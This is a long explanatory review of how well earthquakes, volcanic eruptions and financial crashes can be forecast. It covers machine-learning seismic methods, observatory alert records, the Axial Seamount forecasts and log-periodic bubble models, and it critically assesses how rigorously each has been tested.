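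QuakeGPT is a neural network that forecasts the indicator rather than earthquakes. The real catalog was too short to train it, so Nanjo and colleagues used a 1,000-year catalog simulated with ETAS. A network trained this way cannot learn anything about real faults that ETAS leaves out. Its forecasts one month ahead were close to the observed values except when a new burst of earthquakes began, which is when a warning would have been most useful. The team also corrected two errors in an earlier version of the code. The network had been able to use values from the month it was forecasting and later months, and the developers had chosen the final network by its performance on the test data.

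Karimpouli and colleagues, at the GFZ Helmholtz Centre for Geosciences in Germany, ran the *Nature Communications* study that found unusual clustering before some large earthquakes but not others. They grouped related earthquakes into families and described each family with about 100 measurements, such as how tightly its earthquakes clustered and how much strain they released. An algorithm sorted similar families into four or five categories without information about when the large earthquake would happen.

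One category, marked by tight clustering and high release of strain, appeared mainly in the last eight months before the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey, the last three months before L'Aquila, and the last two weeks before the 2014 Iquique earthquake in Chile. The team found nothing similar before the 2016 Amatrice earthquake in Italy. At Noto, the most extreme category appeared after a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, but activity had returned to a less extreme pattern before the magnitude 7.5 earthquake in 2024.

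The researchers had chosen the first three cases because earlier studies had found unusual activity before those earthquakes. They also tried several sorting algorithms on the Turkish data and preferred those whose categories matched the known history. The algorithm could therefore describe a change that seismologists already recognized, but this does not show that it could recognize one in advance.

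To imitate a real forecast, the team fitted the method to the early years of each catalog and then ran it forward in time. A new category emerged about two weeks before the Iquique earthquake and about a month before the L'Aquila earthquake. In Turkey, one emerged in mid-2022. GFZ's *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered* calls this test prospective, but the researchers already knew that each sequence ended in a large earthquake. Measuring the false alarm rate would require running the method for years on many faults. Karimpouli said the result "does not mean we can predict earthquakes in a deterministic way."

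Two other claims have the same weakness. UAF Geophysical Institute's *UAF scientist’s method could give months’ warning of major earthquakes* describes a machine-learning method that found unusual low-level activity before two past earthquakes, in Alaska and California. *Increasing High-frequency Seismic Radiation before Large Earthquakes* (Ben-Zion, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-frequency ground vibrations increased for several years before earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in California, Japan, Turkey and Taiwan. This result comes from continuous recordings, which may contain information that earthquake catalogs leave out. If the increase is real and uncommon at other times, it could make better forecasts possible, but a warning that lasts for years would still not give the earthquake's date.

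## Forecasting volcanic eruptions

Volcanologists have had more success with short-term warnings than seismologists, who still have no reliable precursor. Before an eruption, magma (molten rock) has to rise to the surface, usually through several kilometers of rock. On the way it causes small earthquakes, pushes up the ground and releases gases such as sulfur dioxide. These changes can last for hours or months. They also happen beneath a known volcano, so an observatory can put its instruments in the right place. The Parkfield earthquake, by contrast, began about 20 kilometers from where seismologists expected it.

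Magma often stops before it reaches the surface. An observatory that detects rising magma still has to judge whether it will erupt, when, and how violently.

### The failure forecast method

The best-known way to turn these signals into a date comes from the study of landslides. Voight (1988), in *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions*, applied a law for the failure of materials under stress:

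dX/dt = A X^α,

where X is the rate of some warning signal, such as earthquakes per day, and A and α are constants. When α is greater than 1, the rate grows so fast that it becomes infinite at a definite time. Real rates can't do that, but the method takes this time as an estimate of when the rock will give way and let the magma out.

If α is 2, the calculation is very simple, because the inverse of the rate falls in a straight line:

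1/X = A(t_f − t),

where t_f is the time of failure. Suppose a volcano has 10 earthquakes on day 0 and 20 on day 5. The inverse rates are 0.10 and 0.05, so the line falls by 0.01 a day and reaches zero on day 10. If the method is working, there should be about 50 earthquakes on day 8 and 100 on day 9.

The same two counts fit other values of α equally well. With α = 3, the line bends downward and reaches zero on day 6.7. With α = 1.5, it flattens out and reaches zero on day 17. With α = 1, the rate doubles every five days but never becomes infinite, so the method gives no date. More data will show which curve fits best, but the curves differ most near the end, when there is little time to act. The counts also vary randomly. A volcano that averages 20 earthquakes a day will often have 16 or 24. A count of 16 on day 5 would move the forecast date to about day 13, and a count of 24 would move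 it to about day 9.

The line also bends when conditions underground change. If magma stalls, the earthquake rate levels off and the projected date moves later. If magma rises through an open passage, it breaks little rock, and there may be no acceleration to measure.

Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, showed how the method might have worked for two past episodes of lava-dome growth at Mount St. Helens and two past explosive eruptions at Redoubt, in Alaska. Chastin and Main (2003), in *Statistical analysis of daily seismic event rate*, found that a straight-line fit could give only a short-term forecast. They also found that Voight's equation described earthquakes between eruptions as well as it described those before eruptions, so a good fit does not show that an eruption is coming. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano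 eruption*, complained that most studies of eruption prediction described a single success and never measured how reliable the method was.

The failure forecast method resembles the accelerating-seismicity hypothesis, which did badly when researchers tested it on earthquakes. Volcanologists at least know which volcano to study, but they still have to choose which signal to analyze and what date to start from.

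### Five crises

In July 1976, steam explosions began at La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Scientists publicly disagreed about whether magma was rising, and officials evacuated about 73,000 people for more than three months. No magma reached the surface. The evacuation may still have been reasonable given what officials knew, but it was expensive, and it became the standard example of a false alarm.

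Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, erupted on 13 November 1985 after a year of unrest. The eruption melted part of the summit ice, and the resulting mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero. A hazard map published the month before had shown Armero in the path of such mudflows, and the 1985 flows took more than two hours to reach the town. Officials had enough information to save most of the town even after the eruption began, but they did not get people to leave.

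Pinatubo, in the Philippines, had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began in April 1991. Philippine and American scientists installed seismometers and drew up a five-level alert scheme to explain the growing unrest to officials. Tens of thousands of people had left by 15 June, when the volcano produced one of the largest eruptions of the century. The scientists later estimated that the warnings had saved at least 5,000 lives.

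Steam-driven explosions are harder to foresee, because hot rock can turn groundwater to steam without any new magma rising. Ontake, in Japan, killed 63 hikers on 27 September 2014 while its alert was at the lowest level. Small earthquakes had increased about two weeks earlier, to 85 in one day, but then became less frequent. An analyst using the inverse-rate method would have thought the danger was receding. Clear tremor began only 11 minutes before the explosion.

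Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, erupted on 9 December 2019 with 47 people on it, and 22 of them died. Scientists had raised the alert level three weeks earlier, but tours continued. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues later identified a seismic pattern before the eruption that also appeared before eruptions at other volcanoes (*Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption*, 2022). If the pattern proves reliable in real time, scientists may be able to detect warning signs of some steam explosions.

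### How often observatories give warning

Famous cases can't show how often warnings succeed. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with what happened in 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. Observatories never raised the alert in 75 cases, and in 76 they raised it only after the eruption had begun. In five more they raised it beforehand but lowered it too soon. The other 38 eruptions, about 19%, began with a raised alert in force, but in 28 of those the alert was too low for the danger.

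Observatories also raised alerts that no eruption followed, and Winson and colleagues say these made up 33% of all alerts, which implies about 59. Adding the 38 appropriate alerts and the five lowered too soon gives about 102 alerts raised before any eruption. Of these, 37% were still in force when an eruption began. The average volcano in the sample erupted about once every seven years, so a one-month alert issued at random would have caught an eruption only about 1% of the time. The comparison is rough, because some alerts lasted much longer than a month and some volcanoes erupt far more often than others, but the gap is large enough to suggest real skill.

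Winson and colleagues count the alerts without eruptions as appropriate because the volcanoes were showing unrest, and this raises the success rate to 55%. That is fair if an alert level only describes a volcano's condition, but it is too generous as a test of forecasting, because an alert raised during unrest can't count as a false alarm.

Appropriate alerts preceded 29% of eruptions at closed-vent volcanoes, compared with 15% at open-vent volcanoes. Closed-vent volcanoes stay sealed for decades or longer, so rising magma has to break rock, which produces detectable signs. Open-vent volcanoes erupt often and through clearer passages. Appropriate alerts were also more common before larger eruptions. They preceded about 30% of eruptions that scored at least 3 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), a scale of eruption size from 0 to 8.

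Alert levels reflect human decisions as well as physical signals. At Sinabung, in Indonesia, officials held off on declaring the highest level in 2013 while ash was rising 7 to 10 kilometers, because few people were in danger. Observatories may also delay an alert for fear of causing alarm or driving away tourists. Alert records therefore likely understate what forecasters could have known.

*Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018) covers 53 eruptions from 1989 to 2017. The observatory gave advance warning of seven out of 21 eruptions at volcanoes with a working local network of seismometers, and two out of 32 at volcanoes without one. The warnings came between half a day and 130 days before the eruptions.

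The observatory did best with large eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years. It forecast all four, although a method that worked only half the time would still get all four about 6% of the time. It forecast only three of the 16 monitored eruptions at volcanoes with shorter quiet periods. Even a large eruption at a monitored volcano can begin without a warning. Okmok had a seismic network in 2008, but its VEI 4 eruption began about three hours before the observatory issued a notice.

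Cameron and colleagues also looked at what followed the 31 times the observatory raised a monitored volcano's alert level from green to yellow. In eight cases the volcano was already erupting, in six it erupted later, and in 17 there was no confirmed eruption. Of the 23 alerts that came before any eruption, about one in four was followed by one. Yellow means unrest and does not predict an eruption, so the 17 alerts without a confirmed eruption should not be counted as errors. The one clear false alarm was at Spurr in late 1992, when the observatory twice told people to expect a large eruption within 24 to 48 hours.

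### Axial Seamount

Forecasting eruptions months or years ahead is much harder. The most open attempt has been at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 480 kilometers off Oregon that erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Magma collecting beneath it lifts the seafloor, which drops again during an eruption. In *Axial Seamount*, Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues (2021) describe how they used this pattern to forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead, within a one-year window. At a rate of one eruption every eight or nine years, a forecast with a one-year window would be right by chance about 11% of the time.

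The method assumes that the volcano will erupt when the seafloor returns to roughly its previous height. Oregon State University's *Inflation Threshold Forecasts* explains that the forecasters divide the remaining distance by the average rate of uplift over the last three months. If the seafloor has 40 centimeters left to rise, for example, the forecast eruption is two years away at a rate of 20 centimeters a year and four years away at 10. The rate at Axial has varied widely, so the forecast dates have too.

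By January 2021 the seafloor had regained 83% of the height it lost in 2015, and Chadwick and colleagues expected an eruption between 2022 and 2026. Uplift then slowed. In early 2024 it sped up again and earthquakes became more frequent, and Chadwick forecast an eruption before the end of 2025. None came, although the seafloor had risen above its 2015 level. *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all*, in Science News, quotes Chadwick as saying, "In retrospect, we got lucky in 2015."

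Chadwick (2026) moved the forecast to the end of 2026 and joked about "moving the goal posts again." He now also uses earthquake counts, assuming that Axial will erupt once it reaches about 500 earthquakes a day, a threshold taken from the months before the 2015 eruption. As of 10 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, Axial had not erupted. Even an eruption before the deadline would be weak evidence for the new threshold, because someone who renews a one-year forecast every year will eventually be right.

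A second group is running a stricter test on the same volcano. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, fit a curve to the uplift and the energy released by earthquakes:

Ω(t) = A + {B + C cos[ω ln(t_c − t) − φ]}(t_c − t)^m.

Without the cosine term, this is the accelerating curve that Bowman's group fitted to earthquakes in California. The cosine adds pulses that come closer together as the critical time t_c approaches, so the model can treat an uneven rate of uplift as information rather than noise. Sornette's group had earlier used the same model on financial bubbles. The model had also matched 109 past landslides, eruptions and similar events, but a curve with seven adjustable parameters can fit many different sets of past data.

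Lei and colleagues therefore write each new forecast in a sealed document and publish only its hash, a string of characters calculated from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different hash. They had issued 12 forecasts by 8 November 2026 and promise to release all of them after the next eruption, whether the forecasts succeed or fail.

This prevents the forecasters from rewriting or hiding a forecast. But they plan to develop the criteria for success after they release the documents, which leaves some room for judgment. They could remove that room by committing now to a score such as information gain over Axial's base rate. The 12 forecasts also share most of their data and concern a single eruption, so they count as far fewer than 12 independent tests.

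Forecasts can be tested much faster at Kīlauea, in Hawaii. Its current eruption began in December 2024 and consists of short episodes of lava fountaining separated by pauses. Johanson (2026), a geophysicist at the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory, explains that the observatory bases its forecast windows on how long the magma storage system takes to replace the magma it has just erupted. Small episodes therefore lead to short pauses. Big Island Video News' *Kīlauea Volcano Update for Wednesday, July 8* (2026) reports that the observatory expected episode 51 between 11 and 15 July, after uneven swelling of the ground had pushed the window back.

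Kīlauea had fifty episodes in about 18 months, or about one every 11 days. If they came at random, a forecast with a five-day window would be correct about 36% of the time, so a few correct forecasts would be weak evidence of skill. But forecasters there can test dozens of forecasts in a year or two, while Axial has erupted three times since 1998.

### Automatic alarms and machine learning

One recent method has a long record of real use at Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of La Réunion that erupts about twice a year. In 2025 François Beauducel and colleagues reported on the faint signal it detects, which they call "jerk," the rate at which acceleration changes. As magma pushes upward, the ground moves and tilts very slowly, and a sensitive seismometer can detect this from kilometers away.

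According to SciTechDaily, the observatory installed an automatic jerk alarm in April 2014, using one station 8 kilometers from the summit. Through 2023, the alarm warned of 92% of the 24 eruptions, between a few minutes and 8.5 hours in advance. Sciworthy gives the count as 22 out of 24, with late alarms in June 2019 and February 2020. These results were prospective, and chance can't explain them, because at that volcano's rate of eruptions, a randomly chosen 8.5-hour period has about a 0.2% chance of containing the start of one.

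The 92% figure is a hit rate and does not count alarms that were not followed by an eruption. Jerk signals sometimes come from magma that stops underground. A bulletin from the volcano's observatory, OVPF-IPGP (2026), describes a swarm of small earthquakes, most below magnitude 1, and a jerk signal of just 0.1 billionths of a meter per second cubed. Magma had moved up from a shallow reservoir but did not reach the surface. An eruption alarm in such a case would be false, even though it correctly detected moving magma.

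The observatory was already good at warning of eruptions without the jerk alarm. *Reappraisal of gap analysis for effusive crises at Piton de la Fournaise* reports that it anticipated and responded to 81 eruptions between 1979 and September 2021. The alarm's main advantage is that it works automatically with a single station. IPGP, the observatory's parent institute, suggests this could make it valuable at volcanoes with few instruments. It is still uncertain whether the alarm works at other volcanoes. GFZ announced a test at Etna, in Italy, to begin in 2026.

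Machine learning may help with another problem, the shortage of examples. Many volcanoes have not erupted since anyone put seismometers on them, so an algorithm has no eruptions there to learn from. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) pooled seismic records of 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes over 73 years. They trained a model to recognize changes that recur before eruptions, then tested it on volcanoes they had left out of the training data. It did nearly as well as models trained on the volcano being tested. This suggests that volcanoes share some warning signs, and that an algorithm can learn more from the pooled records than from any one volcano.

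But the eruptions had all happened already, and a model that does well on past records can still raise many false alarms in daily use. A model might catch 90% of eruptions two days ahead and raise a false alarm in only 1% of ordinary two-day periods. A volcano that erupts once in seven years has nearly 1,300 such periods per eruption, so the model would raise about 13 false alarms in that time. Only about 7% of its alarms would be right, though that might still be good enough for closing a hiking trail.

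### Sensors, physics and computing

Most of the measured improvement in eruption warnings appears to come from sensors. In Alaska, the success rate was 33% with a local seismic network and 6% without one. Winson and colleagues found that the share of appropriate alerts rose from 14% at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers to 43% at those with three or four plus GPS and gas measurements. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sensors, because governments tend to put more instruments and staff on the volcanoes that worry them most. But nearby sensors have a simple physical advantage, since the signals from small earthquakes and slight swelling weaken with distance.

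Ahyi, an underwater volcano in the Northern Mariana Islands, has no local instruments. USGS's *Northern Mariana Islands Weekly Update* (2026) says the agency is therefore "unable to forecast or warn of impending eruptions." The agency can check satellite images for discolored water and monitor signals from distant stations, but both methods mostly detect activity that has already begun. A better algorithm would help only if the distant stations had recorded some earlier sign.

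Adding sensors at Axial has not been enough to forecast its eruptions precisely. A cable carries real-time data to shore from about 150 instruments there and across the surrounding tectonic plate, and researchers can measure the seafloor's height to within a few centimeters. They still do not know how much pressure the rock above the magma can withstand, or whether that changes between eruptions. The height the seafloor reached in 2015 turned out not to be a fixed threshold for eruption. A better physical model, which Lei and colleagues are trying to develop, might narrow the range of forecast dates using existing data. That range may stay wide if the rock's breaking point depends on small cracks that no instrument can detect.

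Computing has contributed less so far. The inverse-rate method needs only a pencil and graph paper, and the jerk alarm depends mainly on a sensitive seismometer and on knowing what to look for. Computers do let observatories watch many volcanoes at once and respond within minutes. A newer use, pooling records from many volcanoes, probably has the most room to grow because it avoids the long wait for any single volcano to erupt, but it still requires that someone recorded those eruptions. Coombs, of the Alaska Volcano Observatory, also lists fast-rising, fluid magma and small eruptions among the conditions that leave less time for a warning, and those would limit even a perfect analyst.

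## Predicting financial crashes

Like large earthquakes, stock market crashes are rare and sudden. The data are far better, because exchanges record every trade, and anyone who could predict crashes could become very rich. But unlike faults and volcanoes, traders react to forecasts, which limits what anyone can predict in public, however good their data.

### Cowles's test of market forecasters

The first large test of market forecasters began at the end of 1927, almost two years before the crash of 1929. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) examined 45 professional agencies. Some picked individual stocks, and others predicted the direction of the whole market.

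Neither the stock pickers nor the market forecasters did well. According to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, 16 financial services made about 7,500 recommendations in four and a half years, and their picks did 1.43% a year worse than the average stock. Twenty fire insurance companies did 1.20% a year worse. An investor who followed the 24 publications that forecast the whole market would have earned 4% a year less than the average of random forecasts. Cowles also compared the forecasters with 24 imaginary ones who acted at random. The best real forecasters did no better than the best imaginary ones, and the worst real forecasters did worse than the worst imaginary ones. For 1931, when the market fell 54%, Cowles counted 16 forecasts of a rise for every three of a fall, according to The Irrelevant Investor.

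*Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles, 1944) followed 11 of the publications for up to 15 and a half years. To score them, Cowles assumed that a reader put all their money into stocks when a forecast was fully optimistic, half when it was doubtful, and none when it was fully pessimistic. On average, following the forecasts returned 0.2% a year more than always keeping half the money in stocks. The publications made 4,712 optimistic forecasts and 1,085 pessimistic ones, although the market ended the period a third lower than it began. Cowles suspected that readers preferred good news.

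Cowles traced one successful forecaster's record back to 1903 and found a return of 14.2% a year, against 10.9% for holding the stocks in the Dow Jones industrial average. The forecaster followed trends, and there was some evidence that they existed. Over a century of monthly prices, the market continued in the same direction 748 times out of 1,198, or about 62% of the time. But in 1960 the economist Holbrook Working showed that averaging prices over each month creates such runs even when prices move at random. Monthly averages of a random series continue in the same direction about 58% of the time, so much of the pattern may have come from the averaging.

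Cowles found that Hamilton, a Wall Street Journal editor, had been right in 45 of 90 forecasts and would have earned followers 12% a year, against 15.5% for the Dow. Dimand and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, recount a later objection that this comparison ignored risk. An investor who sometimes leaves the market takes less risk than one who always stays in, so a lower return can still reflect some skill.

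### How a trusted prediction undermines itself

Economists explain the poor record of professional forecasters with the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that stock prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use it to beat the market reliably. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* (Malkiel, 2003) reviews challenges from economists who emphasize psychology and from others who think returns are partly predictable. Even the critics have to deal with reflexivity, which is easiest to see with a single share.

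Suppose a share costs $100, and a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces that it will fall to $70 next month. Owners try to sell immediately, but nobody will pay $100 for something they expect to be worth $70, so the price falls to about $70 the same day. The crash has come a month early, which makes the prediction wrong.

Now suppose traders think the forecaster has only a 10% chance of being right, and the share will otherwise still be worth $100. The price falls to about $97 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70). The crash can still come next month, because most traders don't expect it. A public prediction of a crash date can therefore come true on schedule only while traders doubt it. A forecaster who got several dates right would gain their trust, which would make the next prediction fail.

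A public forecast is less likely to make itself wrong by moving the price if it gives a probability. If the forecaster announces a 10% chance of a fall to $70, the price drops to $97 and the forecast can remain accurate. A secret prediction also avoids the problem, at least until the forecaster's own trades start to move the price.

In real markets, a trader who wants to profit from a fall usually has to borrow shares and sell them, which is expensive and can lead to ruinous losses if the price rises first. Some overpricing can therefore last even when many traders recognize it. A prediction can also cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened, if it lowers prices enough to force investors who borrowed money to sell. It can prevent a crash if investors respond by paying off their debts in time.

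The efficient-market hypothesis also has a reflexive problem. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that research costs money. If prices already contained everything that research could reveal, people who paid for research would earn no more than people who just looked at the price, so they would stop paying. Prices would then no longer contain the information, and research would become profitable again. The market can settle only where prices reveal some but not all of the information and the profits from research just cover its cost.

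In their model, as long as some traders do the research and others don't,

Var(return | price) / Var(return | research) = e^(2ac),

where a is how strongly traders dislike risk and c is the cost of the research. The left side compares the uncertainty of a trader who sees only the price with that of a trader who has done the research. As research gets cheaper, the ratio approaches 1 and there is less left to gain. An AI system can make money on a prediction market under this argument if it knows something that the price doesn't yet reflect, but its advantage will shrink once many traders can buy the same analysis cheaply.

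### A model of rupture applied to prices

Didier Sornette, whose group is now forecasting the Axial Seamount eruption, studied how materials break before he turned to markets. In *Stock market crashes, Precursors and Replicas*, Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud analyzed the crash of October 1987 with a formula that researchers had first used for the sounds a composite material makes before it fails, and then for earthquakes in California. American stock indexes fell by about 30% in less than a week, and 19 of 23 major national markets fell by more than 20% that month. Investigators had not found a clear cause.

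Sornette's later work usually writes the formula, known as the log-periodic power law, as

ln P(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ],

where P is the price and t_c is the most likely time for the bubble to end. A is the logarithm of the price the market would reach at that time. As at Axial, the second term makes the curve steepen (B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1) and the third adds waves. C sets their size, ω sets how quickly they shorten, and φ shifts them in time. Each full wave is shorter than the one before by a factor of e^(2π/ω). With ω = 6.36, a typical value for past crashes, the factor is about 2.7, so successive peaks might come 270, 100, 37 and 14 days before t_c.

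The theory behind the curve also tries to explain why traders who see the danger don't sell. Suppose a crash would cut prices by 25% and has a 1% chance of happening on any given day. Traders will stay in the market if prices rise by about 0.25% on each day without a crash, which is enough to compensate them for the risk. The theory assumes that traders increasingly imitate one another during a bubble. This raises the daily chance of a crash, so prices have to rise faster to keep traders in the market. To explain the waves in the curve, the theory also assumes that traders influence one another through a hierarchy of groups. In this theory, traders can know that a crash is likely without knowing when it will come, and the bubble may end without one.

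For the 1987 crash, the full formula left less than a third as much unexplained variation as steady growth did, and it put the critical time within a few days of the crash. But the accelerating curve without waves was only about 10% better than steady growth, so nearly all the improvement came from the waves, which need extra adjustable numbers. The test was also done after the crash. In 1999, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit nevertheless wrote in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* that their analysis "opens the road to financial crash forecasting."

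Other physicists used similar ideas to conclude that crashes cannot be predicted. Buchanan (2001), in *Is earthquake prediction just literature?*, describes the idea that markets are permanently unstable, as some researchers believe the Earth's crust is. If so, no amount of data or computing will reveal which small disturbance will grow into a crash. In Sornette's model, by contrast, the market becomes unstable over months or years and prices behave differently before a crash, which gives a forecaster something to measure.

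### Many curves for the same prices

Even if Sornette's formula is correct, it gives only a rough date. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010), Brée, Challet and Peirano measured how strongly each of the formula's seven adjustable numbers affects its fit to 834 days of prices before the 1987 crash of the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main stock index. Small changes to some combinations of the numbers ruined the fit, while changes to others barely affected it. The sensitivities differed by a factor of at least a billion, and the crash date was among the numbers that affected the fit least.

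With ω = 6.36, moving t_c ten days later shifts the waves by 0.21 radians 300 days before the crash and by 0.31 radians 200 days before it (a full wave is 6.28 radians). Changing φ by 0.26 cancels most of this shift and leaves the waves less than 1% of a cycle out of place at both points, so a forecaster can't tell the two dates apart using prices from that period. Thirty days before the crash, the same changes leave the waves about a quarter of a cycle out of place, so the forecaster can identify the right date only when little time is left.

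Brée and his colleagues then tested the formula under ideal conditions. They generated 1,000 artificial price series from the formula itself and added noise similar to that in the 1987 data. The average of the 1,000 estimated crash dates was accurate from about 60 trading days before the crash. But the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time remaining until the crash. Sixty trading days before the crash, the 95% range would run from that same day to 120 trading days ahead.

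A real forecaster has only one series to work with, and real prices may not follow the formula. The formula fitted the 1987 crash unusually well. Brée and colleagues concluded that the published forecast windows were probably too narrow. More computing would help a forecaster find the best-fitting curve, which is hard with this formula, but curves with different crash dates would fit almost as well.

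The small number of waves before a crash is another problem. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested the formula on collapsing networks rather than markets. A check for real waves worked well once they reached about 2 to 5% of the size of the underlying curve. But the formula gave no reliable warning in data where nobody had deliberately added waves, and the paper concludes that it is the wrong tool when the data contain few waves. With ω = 6.36, there are only about three waves between two years and one month before a crash.

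### Tests on Hong Kong's crashes

In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph (2010) checked the formula against the Hang Seng from 1970 to 2008. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% within 60 weekdays of a peak that was the highest in a year, and found 11 crashes. Sornette and Johansen had reported that the parameters m and ω fell within certain ranges before crashes. The best-fitting curves met both conditions in seven of the 11 cases.

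But Sornette and Johansen had already analyzed eight of those crashes, which therefore provide little independent evidence. The other three were in 1981, 2000 and 2007, and only the 2007 crash met the conditions. The best curve for 2007 gave the correct day, but Brée and Joseph had fitted it to prices that ended at the known peak, and someone working in real time would not have known where to stop.

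The methods of the earlier studies also left room for choice. In four of the eight Hong Kong cases, Sornette and Johansen had moved the start of the bubble from the market's lowest point to a date between two months and more than three years later. Of their 30 published curves, 18 slope downward at some point, although the theory requires the expected price to rise throughout a bubble. When two other researchers applied the formula with that requirement to the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, it identified only 65 of the 229 periods that came within a year before a crash.

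All 11 Hong Kong cases ended in a crash, so the test can't show how often the same pattern appears without one. In 2009 Lin, Ren and Sornette claimed that a version of the formula gave few false alarms, because all five bubbles they found in the American S&P 500 index between 1950 and 2008 came before "well-known" crashes. Brée and colleagues counted 12 falls of more than 15% within 12 weeks during that period, and only two of them were among those five crashes.

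### Sealed forecasts of bubbles

Sornette's group agreed that retrospective tests were inadequate. In November 2009 it began the Financial Bubble Experiment, in which it sealed its forecasts and published their hashes, a method it later used for Axial Seamount. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) promised to release every forecast after six months, whether it succeeded or failed. The group kept the forecasts secret partly to avoid causing speculation. Sealing a forecast makes the test cleaner because traders can't react to it, but it also means that nobody can use the forecast as a warning.

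The group tested separately whether it could identify a bubble and whether it could predict when the bubble would end. It compared the first task to diagnosing cancer and the second to estimating how long the patient will live. In the first round it named four bubbles and gave a 90% confidence window for the end of each.

Gold fell 13% in 68 days, starting inside its forecast window, but that window was almost 11 months long. Brazil's stock index stopped growing inside its two-month window, though its largest fall, of 11%, came about two weeks after the window closed. The group counted both as successes. A European bond index had slowed before the group issued its forecast, and it never fell more than 0.7% afterward. Cotton fell 12% inside its window and then recovered, and the group decided the bubble was still growing.

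None of these was a crash in the ordinary sense. The group had said it was looking for moderate bubbles, because major crashes happen only once or twice a decade and testing predictions of them would take too long. But moderate falls are common, so a window of several months will often contain one by chance. The group had not calculated how often, and it had put off defining what would count as a success.

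In the second round, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) named seven more bubbles but gave dates for only four. In the third, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles and gave time windows for 25, most a few weeks long. They later gave most of the 25 the top score for timing, on a scale they called "somewhat subjective." However, about 20 of the 25 assets had a major fall within three days of the last prices used in the forecasts. Many markets fell together that week, so the successes amount to far fewer than 25 independent tests.

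The experiment showed that researchers can publish crash forecasts honestly without influencing the market. To measure forecasting skill, they would also need to fix the scoring rule in advance and apply it to randomly chosen time windows for the same assets.

### Fragile markets and crash dates

Estimating the chance of a crash within a couple of years is easier than predicting its date. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested the economist Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can identify bubbles in advance. They found 40 cases since 1928 in which an American industry's stocks had at least doubled in two years and beaten the rest of the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years.

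The chance of such a crash rose with the size of the boom, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. The pattern also appeared in other countries. A boom was more likely to end badly if prices had accelerated and become more volatile, if companies had issued many new shares, and if new companies' shares had risen faster than old ones'. Four of the 40 cases were parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s, so there were fewer than 40 independent cases.

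Fama was still right about average returns, because the 40 industries performed about as well as the rest of the market over the next two years. The booms that didn't crash often continued, and their gains offset the losses from those that did. For example, if half of all booms end in a 40% fall and the other half in a 60% rise, the average return is a gain of 10%. Investors can therefore know that a market is fragile and still be unable to profit simply by selling, so prices can be efficient in Fama's sense even when crashes are partly predictable. The other signs, such as acceleration and new shares, did help predict returns, which is harder to reconcile with his view.

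Timing was the main difficulty. In the 21 booms that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the industry first met the definition, and rose another 30% in the meantime. A trader who borrowed and sold $100 of shares when the industry first met the definition would have owed shares worth $130 at the peak. A 40% fall would then have reduced the debt to $78 and left a profit of $22, if the trader's lenders had been willing to wait. The other 19 booms did not crash. Health stocks, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

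A bubble can be hard to recognize even afterward. Brée and Joseph cite a 1996 study that used a neural network to model the value of American stocks in the 1920s and rejected the claim that a bubble caused the 1929 crash.

### Recessions and banking crises

Economists who forecast recessions have a longer and better documented record. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. The average private forecast missed 148 of those 153 cases in April of the year before, and still missed 35 in October of the recession year. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts missed 147 and 40. An economist quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2019) said that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

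False alarms were rare. The private forecasts made in April of the year before predicted 13 recessions, and five happened. That is 38%, about three times the base rate, so the forecasters had some skill the few times they predicted a recession.

The form of the forecasts makes the record look worse than it is. If an economist sees a 30% chance that output will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, the average is growth of 1.5%. Reporting that average is reasonable, but it hides the risk of a recession and counts as a miss if one comes. Forecasts that gave probabilities could be tested more fairly. This doesn't fully excuse the forecasters, who also revised their numbers too slowly as bad news arrived. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack information or fear for their reputations, but they found the same slowness before booms, which points more toward a lack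 of information.

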